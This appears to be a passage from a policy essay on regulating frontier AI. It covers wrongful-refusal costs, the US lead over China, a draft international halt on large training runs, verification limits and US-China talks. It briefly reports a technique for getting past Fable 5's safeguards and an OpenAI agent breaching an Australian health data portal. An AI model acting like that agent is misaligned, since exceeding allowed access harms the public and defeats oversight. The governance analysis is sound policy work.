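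Conflict-of-interest rules should cover outside evaluators as well as officials. Neither group should hold shares in a developer, and senior assessors should wait a year or two before joining a company they have assessed. But barring everyone who has ever worked for a developer would leave the agency with few people who could read a training log. If the agency appoints the evaluators, it could also pay them out of the fees.

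Developers need a quick appeal to a judge, and the Fable 5 case suggests that their customers do too. Legion, a small company that makes software for lawyers, sued because the order cut off its Canadian staff. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). The controls ended a week later. In an emergency, the agency could stop a model first, publish its reasons within days and defend them in court within weeks.

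Deadlines help honest applicants. If the evidence is still inadequate at the deadline, the law should require the agency to refuse the application and state what is missing. This would protect officials from pressure to give a popular company the benefit of the doubt, and the company would know what to fix.

### The cost of each mistake

A refusal can also be wrong, and the cost can be large. Suppose that delaying a safe Heron by six months would cost its users and developer $5 billion, and that approving a dangerous Heron would cause harm of *L* billion dollars. If *p* is the chance that Heron is dangerous, refusal does less expected damage when:

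*p* > 5 ÷ (5 + *L*)

The agency should refuse once the chance of a $20 billion harm exceeds 20%, or the chance of a $500 billion harm exceeds about 1%. This threshold depends so heavily on the size of the harm, *L*, that Congress would have to say which harms the agency should count.

Wrongful refusals also reduce safety. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group that included cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, so the June order took a defensive tool away from people who were using it to protect computer systems. A way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards reportedly triggered the order. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* contrasts that view with the case for the government, which is that a fast suspension prevents harm and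 experts can judge the technical merits afterwards.

Economists have long argued that drug regulators tend to be too cautious, because the public blames them for a harmful drug but seldom notices the patients who died waiting for a good one. An AI regulator might be too lenient. Its applicants are among the richest companies in the world, and millions of customers notice within minutes when a model disappears. If Heron later caused a disaster, investigators might not be able to trace it to one approval.

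The agency can limit the damage of either mistake by making most decisions temporary, such as a 30-day suspension while it repeats a test or an approval that soon expires. Permission to publish Heron's weights is the exception, because the agency could not undo its effect once the weights were out.

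## Would the rules work if other countries did not adopt them?

A national regulator's powers mostly end at the border. If Congress makes Heron's developer wait for a licence, a Chinese company can keep training a similar model. Engineers and investors may also leave for a country with looser rules. The United States would then have less influence over how people build frontier AI, but it would still face the danger, because a model running in one country can attack computers in another. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, according to Australian authorities, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia.

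The objection is strongest against a ban. If superintelligence could kill everyone, it hardly matters where someone builds it, and a country that stops alone only postpones the disaster until a rival catches up. In the meantime, that country gives up models it could have used for defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

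Some supporters of a worldwide halt accept much of this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

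### How much delay a lead allows

The size of the lead determines how much a country can slow down without falling behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and Stanford University's annual AI Index have both measured the lead.

| Gap | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two top-rated models, both American | Stanford, 2025 | 0.7% in users' ratings, down from 4.9% a year earlier |
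| Between the best American and Chinese models | Stanford, 2025 | 1.7% in users' ratings, down from 9.3% a year earlier |
| Between the American frontier and Chinese models | Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Between the frontier and models with published weights | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months on average |

Users' ratings cannot be converted into months, and people may not notice differences that matter for research or hacking. Epoch's figures are more useful here because they combine many tests, but they compare released models and so exclude models that companies use only internally. All four measurements also predate the acceleration Amodei described in autumn 2026.

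The next table compares a seven-month lead with the delays that various measures would cause. For the waiting periods, it assumes six new models, each of which would double the speed of research. Work continues with the old model during each wait, so a wait delays research by only half its length, and six 14-day waits add 42 days. The table also assumes that China does not slow down.

| Measure | Delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
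|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | 6 weeks | About a fifth |
| Wait of 14 days per model | 42 days | About a fifth |
| Wait of 60 days per model | 180 days | Most of it |
| Wait of 90 days per model | 270 days | All of it, and about two months more |
| The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants | 12 to 24 months | Roughly two to three times the lead |
| ControlAI's halt | 20 years | More than 30 times the lead |

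On these assumptions, the United States could adopt a short waiting period alone without falling behind, but not a long halt. The gap between American developers matters a great deal for a voluntary delay, which slows only one company, but much less under a federal law, which would slow them all.

The calculation probably overstates the loss, because followers copy leaders' published methods and train their models on the answers of stronger ones, so they have less to copy when the leaders slow down. But it may understate the loss during rapid self-improvement, when a developer seven months behind could overtake a leader whose research the law had slowed.

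Published weights are a harder problem because a licence to publish them would cover only developers in the regulator's jurisdiction. Open-weight models lag the frontier by an average of three months, so a foreign group could soon download a model close to the one an American regulator was still examining.

### Extending the rules through chips and customers

A country can influence developers abroad if they need something it controls. In Epoch AI's May 2025 catalogue of large AI clusters, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. The catalogue covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so these shares are rough. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Belfield found that many steps in making chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

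His proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would use this concentration to give governments that want the most advanced chips a reason to adopt the rules. A country could import those chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI.

American export controls offer no such bargain. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. These controls may widen the American lead and so create more room for safety rules at home. But they give China no reason to license its own developers, because it would face the controls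 either way.

Export controls also become less effective as China makes more of its own chips. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to build a domestic supply. He thought that supply was probably many years behind. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed H200s to China, and that a Chinese spokesman called the American controls "economic coercion".

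Governments can also influence foreign developers by setting conditions for access to their customers. A Chinese or American company that wants to sell a general-purpose model in the EU, for example, has to obey the AI Act. This does not work for models that a company uses only internally, or for military laboratories, which have no customers.

### Why both sides might prefer to stop

The competition objection is based on the view that losing the race is the main danger. A country that stopped alone would give its rival enormous power if a superintelligence obeyed whoever built it, but if nobody could control it, the country that built it would suffer along with everyone else.

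Governments are unsure which is true, and that uncertainty affects their choices. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a disaster that ruins both countries is 20% if both race, 12% if only one does, and 2% if both stop. If both race, each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 25% of the loss from the disaster.

| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Own country races | −7.5 | +13 |
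| Own country stops | −12 | −2 |

The figures show the expected result for one country, as a percentage of the cost of the disaster. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But each gets −7.5 if both race and −2 if both stop, so both would gain from an agreement. Each would also gain from secretly breaking it, so the agreement needs inspections. If the prize were worth less than 10% of the disaster's cost, neither country would have a reason to cheat.

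*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled teams that can finish sooner by neglecting safety. It found that adding teams, or making them more hostile to each other, can make a disaster more likely. This result supports coordination, but it does not show that governments would agree on the size of the danger. Amodei wants Washington to work with Beijing on safety, but his November essay still supports export controls.

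### A draft international agreement

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented their plan at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited both the size of training runs and research into better methods.

The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Heron's training would use a thousand times the limit. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

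To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. They would combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, intelligence, whistleblower reports and short-notice inspections. Registering only new chips would not be enough, because a secret project could use old ones. Voluntary registration would not be enough either, because each side would suspect the other of hiding chips.

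Under the rules, nobody could keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip averages 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, 16 would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore do some training that requires approval without being noticed, but it would struggle to exceed the main limit unless it linked many clusters.

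Inspectors at monitored sites would check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would need continuing physical access at first, but tamper-resistant controls in the chips might later replace some visits.

The research restrictions are the most intrusive part. Without them, better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the same limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Approved training runs could use only listed methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

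Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips and the machines that make them. If they began work towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger action to disrupt that work. The agreement would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

The coalition would introduce all this in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence. The intermediate steps could resemble those in Belfield's separate plan, in which governments would test models together and agree on common safeguards before allowing trial inspections of data centres. For chips, they would start with a registry of unique identification numbers, then record each change of owner and audit a random sample, and finally add controls to the hardware. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades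 to build.

A serious weakness of the draft agreement is that it would leave the chips in place, so a country could withdraw and quickly resume training. Destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but it would also end many harmless uses of the chips.

The plan also depends on stopping before AI can do much of the research on its successors. Scher and colleagues say that once models can do that, governments would have to control how people run them as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research suggests this point is close, or that some companies have already reached it. An agreement signed now would probably need tighter controls than the draft contains.

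### What inspectors could verify

The draft's methods would work much better for some parts of a ban on self-improvement than for others.

| What the ban would forbid | Evidence available to foreign inspectors | Likely reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large successor | Chip locations, electricity use and site visits | High, unless the site is hidden |
| Using a new method in an approved run | The training code | Fairly high |
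| Using a new model before a waiting period ends | The date when training finished; use only with internal logs | Low without logs |
| Letting AI agents do the research | Computing power used to run models, but not its purpose | Low without logs |
| Approving AI's work without real review | Nothing visible from outside | Very low |
| Finding a better algorithm in small experiments | Interviews, leaks and intelligence | Low |

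A chip does much the same work whether it runs Heron to serve a customer or to design Heron's successor. To tell these uses apart, an inspector would need to read the instructions and results. Few governments would let a rival do that, because it could expose trade secrets or military work.

Limits on training partly compensate for this, because a company that secretly discovers a better method usually needs a large training run to turn it into a much stronger model. These limits would protect less if later improvements came mainly from fine-tuning or from giving an existing model more time to reason. An international ban on large training runs is also much easier to verify than a ban on automated research.

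### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

So far the US and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents. They held their first discussion of AI within their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which contain no limits on training or research.

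Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that technical discussions had taken place but there was nothing to announce (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

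Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The understanding would not restrict a civilian company's research in any case.

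Both governments have at least endorsed human control in public. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks. His foreign minister had proposed in October that the two countries discuss rules that could apply worldwide, as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. Trump, however, told the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

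Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain then takes over the group's presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to conclude a pact on AI standards at its summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Politico. He would need American and Chinese consent.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, though it is unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The United States could take the first step without waiting for China, since Congress already has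 several bills that would require such reports.
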